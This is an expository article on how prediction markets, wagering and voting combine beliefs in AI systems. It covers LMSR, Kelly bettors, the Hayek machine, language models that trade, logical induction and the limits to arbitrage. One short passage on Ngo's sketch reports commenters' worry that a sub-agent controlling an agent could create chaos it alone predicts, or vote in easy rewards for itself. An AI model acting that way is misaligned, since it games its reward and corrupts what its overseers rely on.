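# Market failures in AI systems that form beliefs by combining many models or sub-agents

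## How a market combines many beliefs into one probability

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose payment depends on whether a statement turns out to be true. Companies and universities have run such markets to forecast sales and elections, because a contract's price is often a good estimate of the event's probability. Computer scientists have borrowed the idea to build reasoning systems in which the traders are programs, which may be sub-agents of one larger agent, learning algorithms, or language models. Each trader stakes something on its belief, and the resulting price is used as a probability. Other systems combine the opinions of several models by simpler means, such as a vote. In both cases, the single belief that results is called the aggregate.

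Economists have studied for decades how markets with human traders fail. Traders who know that a price is wrong may lack the money to correct it. Traders also copy one another. Prices sometimes climb because buyers expect them to climb further, and occasionally a rich trader pushes a price for reasons unrelated to the contract. A market of software traders probably inherits some of these failures, but not all. Which ones it inherits depends on how the contracts pay, how the price moves and what happens to a trader who is wrong.

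### Contracts, prices and settlement

The standard contract pays $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) gives the example of a policymaker who wants to know how likely an avian flu outbreak is, and who offers a security that pays $1 only if the outbreak happens within the year. Suppose the price is $0.30. A trader who puts the probability at 0.40 expects to gain $0.10 by buying a contract, while one who puts it at 0.20 expects to gain by selling. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down until the two balance and the traders have no further reason to trade. The resulting price can naturally be read as the market's probability.

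Arbitrage gives a second reason to read prices as probabilities. A contract on "outbreak" and a contract on "no outbreak" together pay exactly 1, whatever happens. If the pair cost 0.95, anyone could buy both and make 0.05 without risk. Such trading, called arbitrage, profits from a wrong price and corrects it in the process. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) assumes that no such opportunity survives for long, which implies that the prices obey the rules of probability and are therefore consistent with one another. Consistent prices can still be wrong, because 0.99 and 0.01 sum to 1 just as 0.30 and 0.70 do.

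The case that markets are accurate is mostly empirical. The economist Robin Hanson reports some of the evidence in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). The Iowa Electronic Markets, which forecast US presidential elections, came closer than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons, and markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the official sales forecast six times out of eight. The traders in those markets were people, each with some knowledge of their own.

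At settlement, somebody establishes whether the statement is true, and the contracts pay out. Settlement gives traders a reason to care about the truth, since without it a contract is worth only what someone else will pay for it. It also moves wealth, the budget that a trader can stake, from traders who were wrong to traders who were right. In software, wealth is a number that the system keeps for each trader, and like money, it limits how far that trader can move the price.

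### A market maker that always trades

A buyer needs a seller, and in a market with few traders there may not be one. Chen and Pennock describe the resulting spiral, in which few people take part because few others do. Hanson's remedy is an automatic market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts a trade. His version, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), has become the usual choice for artificial markets.

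Let q_i be the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold at the moment. The program keeps a running total of what traders have paid, given by a cost function:

C(q) = b ln( e^(q_1/b) + e^(q_2/b) + … + e^(q_N/b) )

A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of outcome i is the cost per contract of a very small purchase, which is the slope of C in that direction:

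p_i = e^(q_i/b) / ( e^(q_1/b) + … + e^(q_N/b) )

The prices always add up to 1, and the operator chooses a number b that controls how fast they move. If a true-or-false statement is priced at 0.50 and b = 100, moving the price to 0.90 takes about 220 contracts and costs about 161. The trader collects 220 if the statement is true, for a profit of 59, and loses the 161 if it is false. With b = 10, the same move costs about 16.

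The operator pays for this convenience. Chen and Pennock give the worst-case loss as b ln N when the market opens with equal prices on N outcomes, or about 69 for a two-way market with b = 100. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, restates the loss using the opening and closing prices, since the operator's takings depend only on these, however many trades occur in between. If the closing prices are used as the outcome probabilities, the average loss is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the closing prices from the opening ones, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. On average, the operator therefore pays in proportion to how far traders have moved the prices, and hopes that they moved them because they had information. Choosing b is a compromise, because a small b lets a trader with little wealth swing the price, making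 it more or less accurate, while a large b can leave a well-informed trader unable to move it much.

The name comes from the logarithmic scoring rule, an older way to pay a single forecaster. The rule pays b times the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting their true beliefs. Hanson let anyone replace the current forecast if they agreed to pay the previous forecaster what the rule owed. Someone who moves the price of a true statement from p to p′ therefore earns b ln(p′/p). Equivalently, if a forecast's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, a trade earns b times the amount by which it reduces log loss.

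On any single trade, a trader with plenty of money and no fear of losing it does best by moving the price all the way to its own belief. If every trader did this, the price would just be the last trader's belief. The price combines different beliefs only because traders have limited budgets or are unwilling to risk everything on one question.

### Kelly bettors and the weighted average

A trader who stakes everything on each favourable bet maximizes expected profit but eventually loses everything. The Kelly rule is to stake the fraction of wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which also maximizes its long-run growth rate. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analysed a market in which every trader follows this rule. The market has no subsidized market maker. An auctioneer finds the price at which purchases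 equal sales, so trading only moves money between traders. Each trader takes that price as given, without inferring anything about the other traders from it.

Let trader i have belief p_i and wealth w_i, measured as a share of all the wealth in the market, and let the price be p_m. If the trader buys x contracts, it ends with w_i + (1 − p_m)x when the statement is true and w_i − p_m x when it is false. The Kelly bettor picks x to maximize

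p_i ln( w_i + (1 − p_m)x ) + (1 − p_i) ln( w_i − p_m x )

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = w_i (p_i − p_m) / ( p_m (1 − p_m) )

A negative x is a sale. Since every contract bought is a contract sold, the x's of all traders add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves Σ w_i (p_i − p_m) = 0. The shares of wealth add up to 1, so

p_m = Σ w_i p_i

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, with each belief weighted by its holder's wealth.

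Substituting x into the two final amounts shows that settlement changes trader i's wealth to w_i p_i / p_m if the statement is true, and to w_i (1 − p_i) / (1 − p_m) if it is false. These formulas match Bayes' law, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, if w_i is treated as the prior probability that trader i has the right model of the world. Bayes' law multiplies that prior by the probability the model gave to what happened, then divides by the average of that probability over all the models. Settlement does the same to each trader's wealth, although no trader has changed its beliefs.

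For example, three traders might start with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the wealth and assign a statement probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. The price is the average of these probabilities weighted by wealth, which is 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.71.

| Trader | Belief | Share before settlement | Share if the statement is false | Share if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
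| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Price at the same beliefs | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

At a price of 0.71, trader A spends about two thirds of its wealth on contracts from B and C. If the statement proves false, A keeps a little over a third of its wealth, and C's wealth nearly triples. If the next question is of the same kind and the three traders' beliefs haven't changed, the price then opens at 0.50.

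The result that makes such markets attractive to computer scientists concerns the long run. Over any sequence of questions, let L be the total log loss of the market price and L_i the total log loss of trader i's own beliefs. Each settlement multiplies trader i's wealth by the ratio of its probability for what happened to the market's, so after all the questions its wealth is w_i e^(L − L_i), where w_i is its starting share. No trader can own more than everything, so this is at most 1, and therefore

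L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i)

In the example with the false statement, the market's loss is 1.24 and C's is 0.22. The gap of about 1.01 is the logarithm of 2.76, the factor by which C's wealth grew. Since C began with a tenth of the total wealth, C's wealth can grow at most tenfold, so the total gap can never exceed ln 10, or about 2.3. With a hundred traders who start with equal wealth, the market can fall behind the best of them by at most ln 100, about 4.6. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question accumulates about that much loss in seven questions. The bound applies to the whole sequence, however long, and holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

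The guarantee is strong, but it only compares the market with its best trader, who may predict poorly. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), a study of which traders survive in the long run, separates three ways a market might come to predict well: it can average out differing beliefs, shift wealth to the more accurate traders, or let traders learn from the price what others know. In its leading example, all traders save at the same rate and the true odds never change. Wealth then flows to the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth, and the price converges on that trader's beliefs even if they are wrong. When saving rates differ, a trader who saves more can outlast one with more accurate beliefs.

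The guarantee also depends on traders following the Kelly rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a Kelly bettor comes to dominate other traders whose forecasts are no better than its own. However, it may also take money from a trader who forecasts better but bets badly, which makes the price less accurate. A common cautious variant is to stake a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount. This is equivalent to full Kelly betting on the belief λp_i + (1 − λ)p_m, so the trader gives some weight to the price. In a simulation with 100 traders and λ = 0.2, the price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency of the event had steadied near 0.5, like an average that discounts older outcomes. With full Kelly bettors, the price had followed the observed frequency almost perfectly.

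### Learning algorithms as traders

Storkey's machine learning markets are the most direct software version of this idea. Each participant is a learning algorithm with a probability distribution over outcomes and a utility function, which assigns a value to each amount of wealth. The equilibrium price is the combined prediction. With logarithmic utility, which corresponds to Kelly betting, this price is again the wealth-weighted average of the participants' probabilities.

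Other utility functions combine the same beliefs differently. Traders with linear utility who cannot go into debt stake all their wealth, and Storkey describes the resulting price as a weighted median. But the market clears at the price c where traders who believe the probability is above c hold a share c of the wealth, which is the median only when c is one half. Exponential utility gives a geometric mean that does not depend on the traders' wealth. For the three traders above, the price would be 0.71 with logarithmic utility, 0.60 with linear utility and 0.57 with exponential utility.

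In the exponential case, wealth does not affect the price, so a trader that has been wrong a hundred times has as much influence on the price as it did at the start. A system can therefore be formally a market and still lack the correction that settlement brought in the worked example. Storkey's analysis covers algorithms that have already learned their beliefs and leaves learning within the market to later work.

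### The Hayek machine: a market in the right to act

Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices make use of knowledge that no central planner could collect. The good it trades is the right to act and collect reward, as *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes it, rather than a contract on a statement. At each step the sub-agents bid for control, and the highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner, performs one action, keeps any reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. A sub-agent gets richer only if its reward and the next winner's bid add up to more than it paid. A sub-agent that collects no reward can still profit if it leaves the world in a state that makes the next winner bid more than it paid. Credit for a success therefore passes back to the earlier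 actions that led to it.

In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum describes the price as an estimate of the future reward from using an agent, not the probability that something is true. The price also isn't an average of the bids, because the highest bidder takes control and the other bids have no effect on the action.

In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2001) started from random computer code and evolved a system called Hayek that solved almost all random block-stacking puzzles with goal stacks 200 blocks high, where competing methods managed at most 8. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber had trouble reproducing this. In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, they report that their variant typically stalled at stacks of about 5, and write that "making Hayek stable still seems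 to remain an art." When they wired in five sub-agents already known to solve the puzzle, the system reached level 20 within 800 rounds. Allowing sub-agents to have offspring slowed it down again, probably because the newcomers always won the auctions.

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a different auction, in which the best solution for the whole system is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no sub-agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the machine with language models. All their agents run on the same frozen model and differ only in their instructions. The agents pay rent, and new ones replace those that go bankrupt. The system sets each new agent's first bid just above the competing bids so that it gets at least one trial.

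On a set of mathematics problems, a population built on a small Llama model rose from 15.9% to 57.0% correct in its best run. The mean over runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model scored working alone with no restrictions. On questions about company filings, the economy scored 60% and a group of agents that debated scored 50%. Qi and colleagues switch the payments off during testing. The agents still win control by their fixed bids, but they lose no wealth for mistakes made after training.

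### Language models that trade, wager, vote or debate

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, built a market much closer to the textbook version. Ten copies of a language model trade on which of two answers to a question is correct, using a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with liquidity parameter b = 100. They take turns in random order for three rounds, and each sees the current price before trading. Each copy starts with $100 and keeps its gains and losses across 50 questions. Bets settle immediately because the questions come from a test with an answer key.

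The traders do not follow the Kelly rule. A model buys only if its stated confidence c exceeds the price p of the answer it favours, and it then spends a fraction c − p of its wealth, up to 95%. A model with $100 and confidence 0.9 would spend $40 at a price of 0.50, which moves the price to about 0.66. Under the Kelly formula, which ignores the trader's own effect on the price, it would spend $80. The market maker's subsidy also allows total wealth to grow, whereas the proof of the log-loss bound assumed it was fixed. A market of this kind may well work, but the theorem of Beygelzimer and colleagues does not guarantee it.

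*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) describes a method that keeps a market's stakes but not its trading. Each model reports a prediction and a wager once, and the wagers serve as weights in the average. Under an older payment rule, the best wager is either nothing or the maximum, so it gives little information about how much weight a model deserves. Under the paper's rule, WALLA, a model's payment is its wager times its margin over the others' score, minus a charge that grows with the square of the wager. The best wager is then proportional to the model's expected margin, or zero if the model is expected to do worse than the rest by its own estimate. Luo and colleagues note that an overconfident model may wager too much. In their experiments with four small models, the method predicted about as well as methods that train the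 weights centrally.

Most groups of language models have no stakes. Several models answer and the majority wins, one model answers many times and the most frequent answer wins, or the models exchange arguments before giving a final answer. Luo and colleagues class all of these as aggregation with equal weights. This can work very well. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) cites a three-month forecasting tournament in which an ensemble of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people. But equal weights don't adjust to a trader's track record. The plain average of the three beliefs in the worked example is 0.53, and it will still be 0.53 after trader A has been wrong ten times in a row, unless somebody changes the weights.

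### Which of these are markets, and when a failure carries over

Storkey's construction, the system of Begin and colleagues, and the logical inductor are markets in contracts. The logical inductor is a reasoner whose probabilities for logical sentences are prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. The Hayek machine and its successors are also markets, but they trade control and their prices estimate reward. WALLA has stakes and payouts, as a market does, but it is not a market because it has no price that traders can respond to. Ensembles that vote or debate are not markets either, though they also pool several opinions, and members of a debate, like traders in a market, see what others think before they commit themselves.

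A market failure carries over to an AI system when its cause is present in that system, whatever the system is called. Herding requires members who can see one another's choices and, because of them, give their own information too little weight. A debate among language models can meet that condition without any money involved, but a poll of models that answer separately cannot. The polled models may still all make the same mistake, since errors can be correlated without contact between members. A bubble requires traders who can profit from a later price as well as from the truth. Models that vote once have nothing to resell, but a sub-agent in a Hayek machine earns part of its income from what the next bidder pays, so it can profit from a later price even though the system holds no contracts on statements.

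## A reasoner whose beliefs are prices: logical induction

Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about coin tosses and elections well, but not uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the laws of probability require anyone who is certain of the axioms to be just as certain of the digit. But working out the digit takes time, and a reasoner who hasn't done so will be uncertain of it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed treating a reasoner's beliefs about such statements as prices in a market. They extended the idea of a betting market that learns, which Beygelzimer and colleagues had studied with Kelly bettors, to every sentence of a formal language. They proved that a computer program can set the prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy makes unlimited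 profits at limited risk. They offer the program as an ideal against which to compare practical methods, not as software to run.

### Contracts that may never settle

The market's contracts are settled by a deductive process, a program that proves more and more theorems and never retracts any. By day n it has produced a finite set of sentences, D_n. In the standard example, D_n contains all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that have proofs of at most n characters. Every day, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for a contract on each sentence.

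Some contracts never settle, because the axioms neither prove nor refute certain sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every world that is still open. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that respects the words "and", "or" and "not", and it is open on day n if it makes everything in D_n true. Suppose a trader buys ten contracts on one sentence at 0.20 and ten on another at 0.30, spending 5 in total. The deductive process later proves that at least one of the two is true, but never proves either one. In every world still open, at least ten of the contracts pay 1, so the trader is ahead by at least 5 although no contract has settled.

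### Traders and exploitation

A trader in this market is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a rule that gives the size of the order at any prices the market might post. It must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices produces only a tiny change in the order. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n.

Continuity matters because traders' orders depend on the prices, which are themselves set in response to those orders. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.50. A trader that could switch abruptly would buy at any price below 0.50 and sell at any other, so it would trade at every price. If a trader's orders instead change continuously with the price, and it buys at one price and sells at another, then it does neither at some price in between.

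The central definition is that of exploitation. Let T_i be the trader's transaction on day i, including the cash it paid or received, and let W(…) be the value of a set of holdings in world W. A trader exploits the market if the values

W( T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n ), for all days n and all worlds W consistent with D_n

have a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader never risks more than some fixed sum in any open world, while its best-case value eventually passes every figure. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

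For example, suppose a long computation outputs a number. Let A be the sentence that the number is divisible by 4, and let B be the sentence that it is divisible by 2. A implies B, so B should never be cheaper than A. If A costs 0.60 and B costs 0.45, a trader can sell a contract on A, buy one on B and keep the difference of 0.15.

| World | Contract on B | Contract on A (sold) | Cash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
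| Both true | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Only B true | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Only A true | 0 | −1 | 0.15 | −0.85 |

The world in the bottom row is impossible, but it stays open until the deductive process proves that A implies B. After that, each such pair of trades is worth at least 0.15 in every open world. A trader that starts then and repeats the pair daily takes no risk, and if the gap never closes, its gains grow without limit. To make the strategy continuous, the trader can scale its order to the gap, buying 0.15 of a contract when the gap is 0.15 and nothing when there is no gap.

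This trader does not predict whether the number is even. Each member of an ordinary ensemble makes a forecast, but a trader in logical induction can contribute knowledge of a single relation between sentences and ignore everything else.

### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues' program combines all the efficiently computable traders into one large trader, then searches for prices at which the large trader cannot profit. It must limit each trader's losses before combining them, because one trader with unlimited losses could cancel out the gains of a good one.

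The budgeting step gives a trader an allowance b. For each open world, it works out how much money the trader has left and how much today's order could lose there. It then shrinks the whole order until the trader can afford it in all of those worlds. For example, a trader with an allowance of 1 that is down 0.60 in some world has 0.40 left there. If its next order could lose 0.80 in that world, the budgeting step halves the order. If the trader's own strategy has used up the allowance in some open world, the budgeting step permanently stops it from trading. A trader whose losses never reach the allowance trades exactly as it would without a budget.

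The next step forms the "trading firm". The program works through an infinite list that includes every efficiently computable trader at least once, and trader k may not trade before day k. Nobody knows in advance how large an allowance a good trader needs, so the firm contains a copy of each trader for every allowance b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it multiplies that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b). Since a copy can lose at most b, the most that the firm can ever lose is

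Σ_k Σ_b b · 2^(−k−b) = 2

If any trader could exploit the market, a copy with a large enough allowance could too. Its gains, even scaled down, would eventually exceed the most the other copies could lose together, so the firm would also exploit the market. So it is enough to find prices that the firm cannot exploit.

The market maker's job is to find prices at which the firm cannot profit. Given the firm's trading rule for the day, prices can be adjusted by raising the price of every sentence the firm would buy and lowering the price of every sentence it would sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem implies that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, so it cannot profit. The market maker finds a close approximation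 to these prices by trying one list of fractions after another until the firm's trade on day n gains at most 2^(−n) in any world. Over all days these gains add up to less than 1, so neither the firm nor any trader on the list exploits the market.

The market maker in logical induction examines every trader's rule before it posts a price. In that respect, it is closer to the auctioneer in the market of Kelly bettors than to Hanson's market maker.

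### What the criterion guarantees

The guarantees have similar proofs. If the prices had a lasting flaw that an efficient program could detect, someone could write a trader that profits from it forever, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

One guarantee is that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could buy one contract in each trough and sell it at the next peak, gaining at least 0.20 per cycle without ever holding more than one contract. Convergence rules out an endless series of such booms and crashes, but it allows any finite number of bubbles.

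The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Theorems end up at 1 and refuted sentences at 0, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. An arbitrage opportunity between particular sentences, like the one between A and B, therefore cannot last forever. Sentences the axioms leave undecided have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses a trader that spends 0.50 on one contract when the price drops below 0.50, 0.25 on another when it drops below 0.25, and so on, never spending more than 1 in total. If the price sank towards zero, the trader would collect more and more contracts, each worth 1 in any open world where the sentence is true.

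Convergence and coherence are modest achievements on their own. A reasoner could price every sentence at 0 until the deductive process proved it, then move the price to 1, and every theorem would eventually have the right price. Timely learning is harder because it requires prices to be accurate before the proofs are found. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Each particular case can be proved by running the program, though the run may take an extremely long time. A logical inductor learns the pattern, so its price on day n for the statement about input n tends to 1 however long the runs take. It also learns to make its prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" sum to about 1, even while it cannot tell which is correct. More generally, if an efficient program can write down a list of theorems, the inductor's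 price on day n for the nth theorem tends to 1.

Calibration is the guarantee closest to what a user of forecasts wants. Among sentences that the market prices near 0.80, about 80% are true in the long run, provided that the proportion converges. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case in which it doesn't. Sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block are true or false together, depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. A reasoner that cannot compute the digit should price each sentence at 0.50. Yet after a block of a billion true sentences, it looks badly calibrated, because most of the sentences it has priced at 0.50 were true. In such cases, the average error is guaranteed to return close to zero repeatedly, but not to stay there. It does converge to zero if a program can efficiently establish whether each sentence was true before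 the next forecast is due. Even in the limit, then, the market can be wrong about many questions at once if they share a cause that no efficient trader can predict.

### What remains on any particular day

All these guarantees concern the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23. The changed days could be the first billion, so we can't infer anything about a market's prices tomorrow from the fact that it is a logical inductor.

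A program also cannot calculate, in general, how long to wait. Suppose one could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. It could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is ever outside the margin after the computed day. One of these searches would always succeed, because a sentence without a proof has a limiting price below 1. But no program can decide in general which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no program can compute these days.

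The paper acknowledges that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, adds that the inductor's mechanism for updating its beliefs "is not very transparent".

### The dispute over the order of traders

The construction fixes each day's prices, but they depend on the order of the list, which the theorem doesn't specify. The market would still satisfy the criterion if the list began with a trillion traders that place senseless orders. The trader with information about A and B would then have to wait more than a trillion days, and would start with a vanishingly small share of the firm's money.

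A critic who posted as IAFF User 240 on a forum for agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealized agents, objected that the paper's definition of exploitation discards all information about rates. It only distinguishes traders who can make an infinite profit from those who cannot, so it treats a flaw that the market corrects within a week the same as one that it corrects after a billion years. The guarantees therefore hold for one trader at a time. Each flaw shrinks below a given size by some day, but there may be no day by which all of them have, because on any day only finitely many of the infinitely many traders have entered the market.

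The critic compared this with two ways of solving an equation. Newton's method approaches the solution step by step. Trying every fraction in an arbitrary order also gets as close as desired eventually, but it is a poor method. The critic also described a version of the program that stops admitting traders after some astronomically large number. This version would lose all the guarantees that cover every efficiently computable trader, yet no one alive would ever see a difference in its prices.

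Several people defended the paper. One argued that much respectable theory is asymptotic, and that the speed of Bayesian learning also depends on how much prior probability the right hypothesis had. Another pointed out that a uniform guarantee, meaning a day after which no trader has much left to gain, is impossible. A trader's program can contain a list of truths that are hard to compute. After any given day, the market will still at some point price a true sentence below 0.01, and a trader with that sentence on its list can multiply its money a hundredfold. The same defender added that one trader can bet against prices that violate any of a large and growing set of patterns, so it is worthwhile to do well against even finitely many traders.

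The most substantial reply was about the construction instead of the criterion. The program limits how much each trader can gain, and the limit depends on the trader's starting money. The proof yields a figure. The firm as a whole gains less than 1 and the other copies lose at most 2 between them, so the copy of trader k with allowance b gains less than

3 · 2^(k+b)

For trader 10 with an allowance of 1, this limit is about 6,100. If the trader makes 0.10 a day from a persistent mistake in the prices, the mistake can last for about 61,000 days. If the trader can reinvest its profits and grow by 10% a day, it reaches the limit after about 90 days, and trader 100 would need about two years. Like the log-loss bound for Kelly bettors, this limit caps the total damage but doesn't determine when it occurs. The shorter periods assume that contracts settle promptly, since a trader cannot reinvest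 money tied up in open positions.

The low starting stakes are thus less of a problem than they seem, at least for traders who reinvest. The wait before a trader is admitted is a bigger problem. Defenders proposed listing traders by program length, on the usual principle that simple patterns deserve attention first. But there are up to 2^100 programs of 100 bits, and 100 bits is very short for a useful program. A trader of that length might wait something like 2^100 days. A designer could avoid the wait, as one defender suggested, by choosing a few promising traders and admitting them on the first day.

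The critic answered that any success would then be due to the choice of traders and have little to do with the criterion. The critic seems right about the criterion, and the theorem about changing finitely many days nearly proves the point. The defenders are right that the construction has a useful property at finite times, but it protects only against mistakes that some early trader can exploit. The two sides were close by the end, and one defender agreed that practical algorithms would probably not look much like a logical inductor, partly because fixed points are so hard to find.

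### Limiting prices that fail the test

A later forum post showed, more surprisingly, that a market is not a logical inductor if every day it posts the limiting prices that a logical inductor would reach by running forever.

The proof uses sentences that the axioms cannot decide, arranged as a branching tree. Each sentence describes a possible start of an endless string of zeros and ones about which the axioms imply nothing. At level m there are 2^m possible beginnings of length m, and exactly one is correct. Their prices sum to 1, so at least one has a price of 2^(−m) or less. The trader goes through all the sentences in the tree, one per day. Each day it sells what it bought the day before and spends 1 on the next sentence. Since prices never change, it always gets its money back and never has more than 1 at risk. But when it reaches a sentence at level 20 priced at 2^(−20) or less, its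 1 buys at least a million contracts. These are worth at least a million in a world where that sentence is true, and the axioms do not rule out such a world. The figure grows without limit at deeper levels, so the trader meets the definition of exploiting the market. This would not work in the running program, because the market maker accounts for a large order before setting the price.

The post's author concluded that the criterion is too strong, since it constrains how prices move toward the limit as well as the limit itself. One suggested repair was to ignore gains in worlds to which the limiting prices give probability zero. Another was to require that the trader's value grow to infinity in some world, since this trader's value is −1 most of the time and only occasionally shoots up. A commenter then sketched an argument that the second repair would fail too. A trader could buy and hold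 longer and longer conjunctions of sentences, each at a very low price, and would make an infinite amount if every sentence in them were true.

Other researchers were less troubled. One called the result puzzling but far from damning, and described unpublished joint work on a weaker criterion that the fixed prices do satisfy. As the researcher remembered it, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every possible deductive process also meets the original one. If so, the choice between them hardly affects which general-purpose algorithms qualify. People had apparently been asking for a written proof for a year or more without getting one.

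The result probably does not harm the accuracy of the beliefs. The trader never collects its millions, because it sells the contracts the next day for what it paid. Its gains exist only on paper, in worlds to which the market assigns less and less probability. But the result does make it harder to interpret the criterion as a measure of how good a set of probabilities is. A market that prices everything at zero on day 23 can satisfy the criterion, while a market whose prices stay fixed at the probabilities that a logical inductor approaches after unlimited thought fails it.

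### Traders that pay for thinking

Each trader in a logical inductor must finish its work in polynomial time, but the inductor never charges it for computation, which is one reason the inductor is so slow. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has suggested a market in which traders pay for computation. His proposal is an informal sketch from an online discussion, without theorems or experiments, and he presents it as a rough toy model of a rational agent.

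The traders in Ngo's sketch are parts of one mind. They bet on what the agent will observe next, vote on what it should value, and bid for control of its actions, much as in the Hayek machine. They earn money from accurate predictions and from actions that lead to reward, and they spend it on bids, votes and computing time. New traders enter over time, with simpler ones favoured, as in some versions of logical induction. Two traders that perform similar computations can save money by merging. Ngo expects such mergers to replace many narrow traders with a few broad worldviews that cover everything. The mind would then need less computing time, but presumably fewer separate opinions would go into its prices.

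Commenters saw a danger in letting the same traders predict and act. A trader in control of the agent could create chaos that only it can predict and profit by betting on it. It could also use its wealth to vote for rewards that are easy for it to earn. In response to the second worry, Ngo said that other traders would notice the easy rewards and bid up the price of the actions that lead to them. He also said that votes should have diminishing returns, so that a hundred times the money doesn't buy a hundred times the influence. He didn't think a design should rule out such capture entirely, because people sometimes fall into it themselves, for example when they join a cult and then look for evidence that it is right. He left open how two traders would merge, since that depends on what is inside them.

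## Limits to arbitrage: when nobody can afford to correct a wrong price

A logical inductor's prices improve because some trader notices a mistake, bets against it and has enough wealth to move the price. Human traders often can't or won't bet enough to correct a price, even if they know that it is wrong and when it will be corrected. Economists call the reasons for this the limits to arbitrage. Most of them involve traders running out of money before the price is corrected.

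### Arbitrage with other people's money

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with a trade that looks free of risk. Exchanges in London and Frankfurt trade contracts for the same German government bonds, priced at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and will gain 5,000 marks once the two prices meet. But the exchanges require deposits totaling 6,500 marks, and traders must cover their losses as prices move. If the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the arbitrageur must pay in another 5,000. An arbitrageur who doesn't have the money must close the position at a loss, even if the prices were certain to meet later.

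Most professional arbitrageurs invest other people's money, because people who understand a specialized market seldom have large fortunes. Their clients can't follow the strategy, so they judge it by its results. Shleifer and Vishny model the consequences using an asset that arbitrageurs know will be worth exactly 1 at the last of three dates. Other traders are too pessimistic, and without the arbitrageurs would price it at 0.70 at the first date. The arbitrageurs invest all they have, 0.20, which raises the price to 0.90. By the second date, the pessimism has either disappeared or deepened. If it has deepened, the price without arbitrageurs would be 0.60.

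Suppose the pessimism deepens. The price falls, and the arbitrageurs' holdings lose value. Their clients can't tell whether bad luck or bad judgement caused the loss, so some withdraw money. To pay them, the arbitrageurs sell part of a holding that has just become a better investment, which pushes the price down further, to 0.76. Anyone who buys at that price is certain to make 31%, compared with 11% at 0.90, but the arbitrageurs have only 0.16 left and hold less of the asset than before. Arbitrageurs who fear this also invest less at the start. If they put the chance of deeper pessimism at 50%, they invest only 0.17 at the first date, and the price is 0.87.

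Let F be the arbitrageurs' money, p the price and a the strength of the clients' reaction. For arbitrageurs who invested everything at the first date,

F₂ = F₁ ( a p₂/p₁ + 1 − a )

The example uses a = 1.2. At a = 1, clients neither withdraw money nor replace the arbitrageurs' losses. Solving the model for that case, and for one in which clients replace the losses in full, shows how much of the damage the withdrawals cause.

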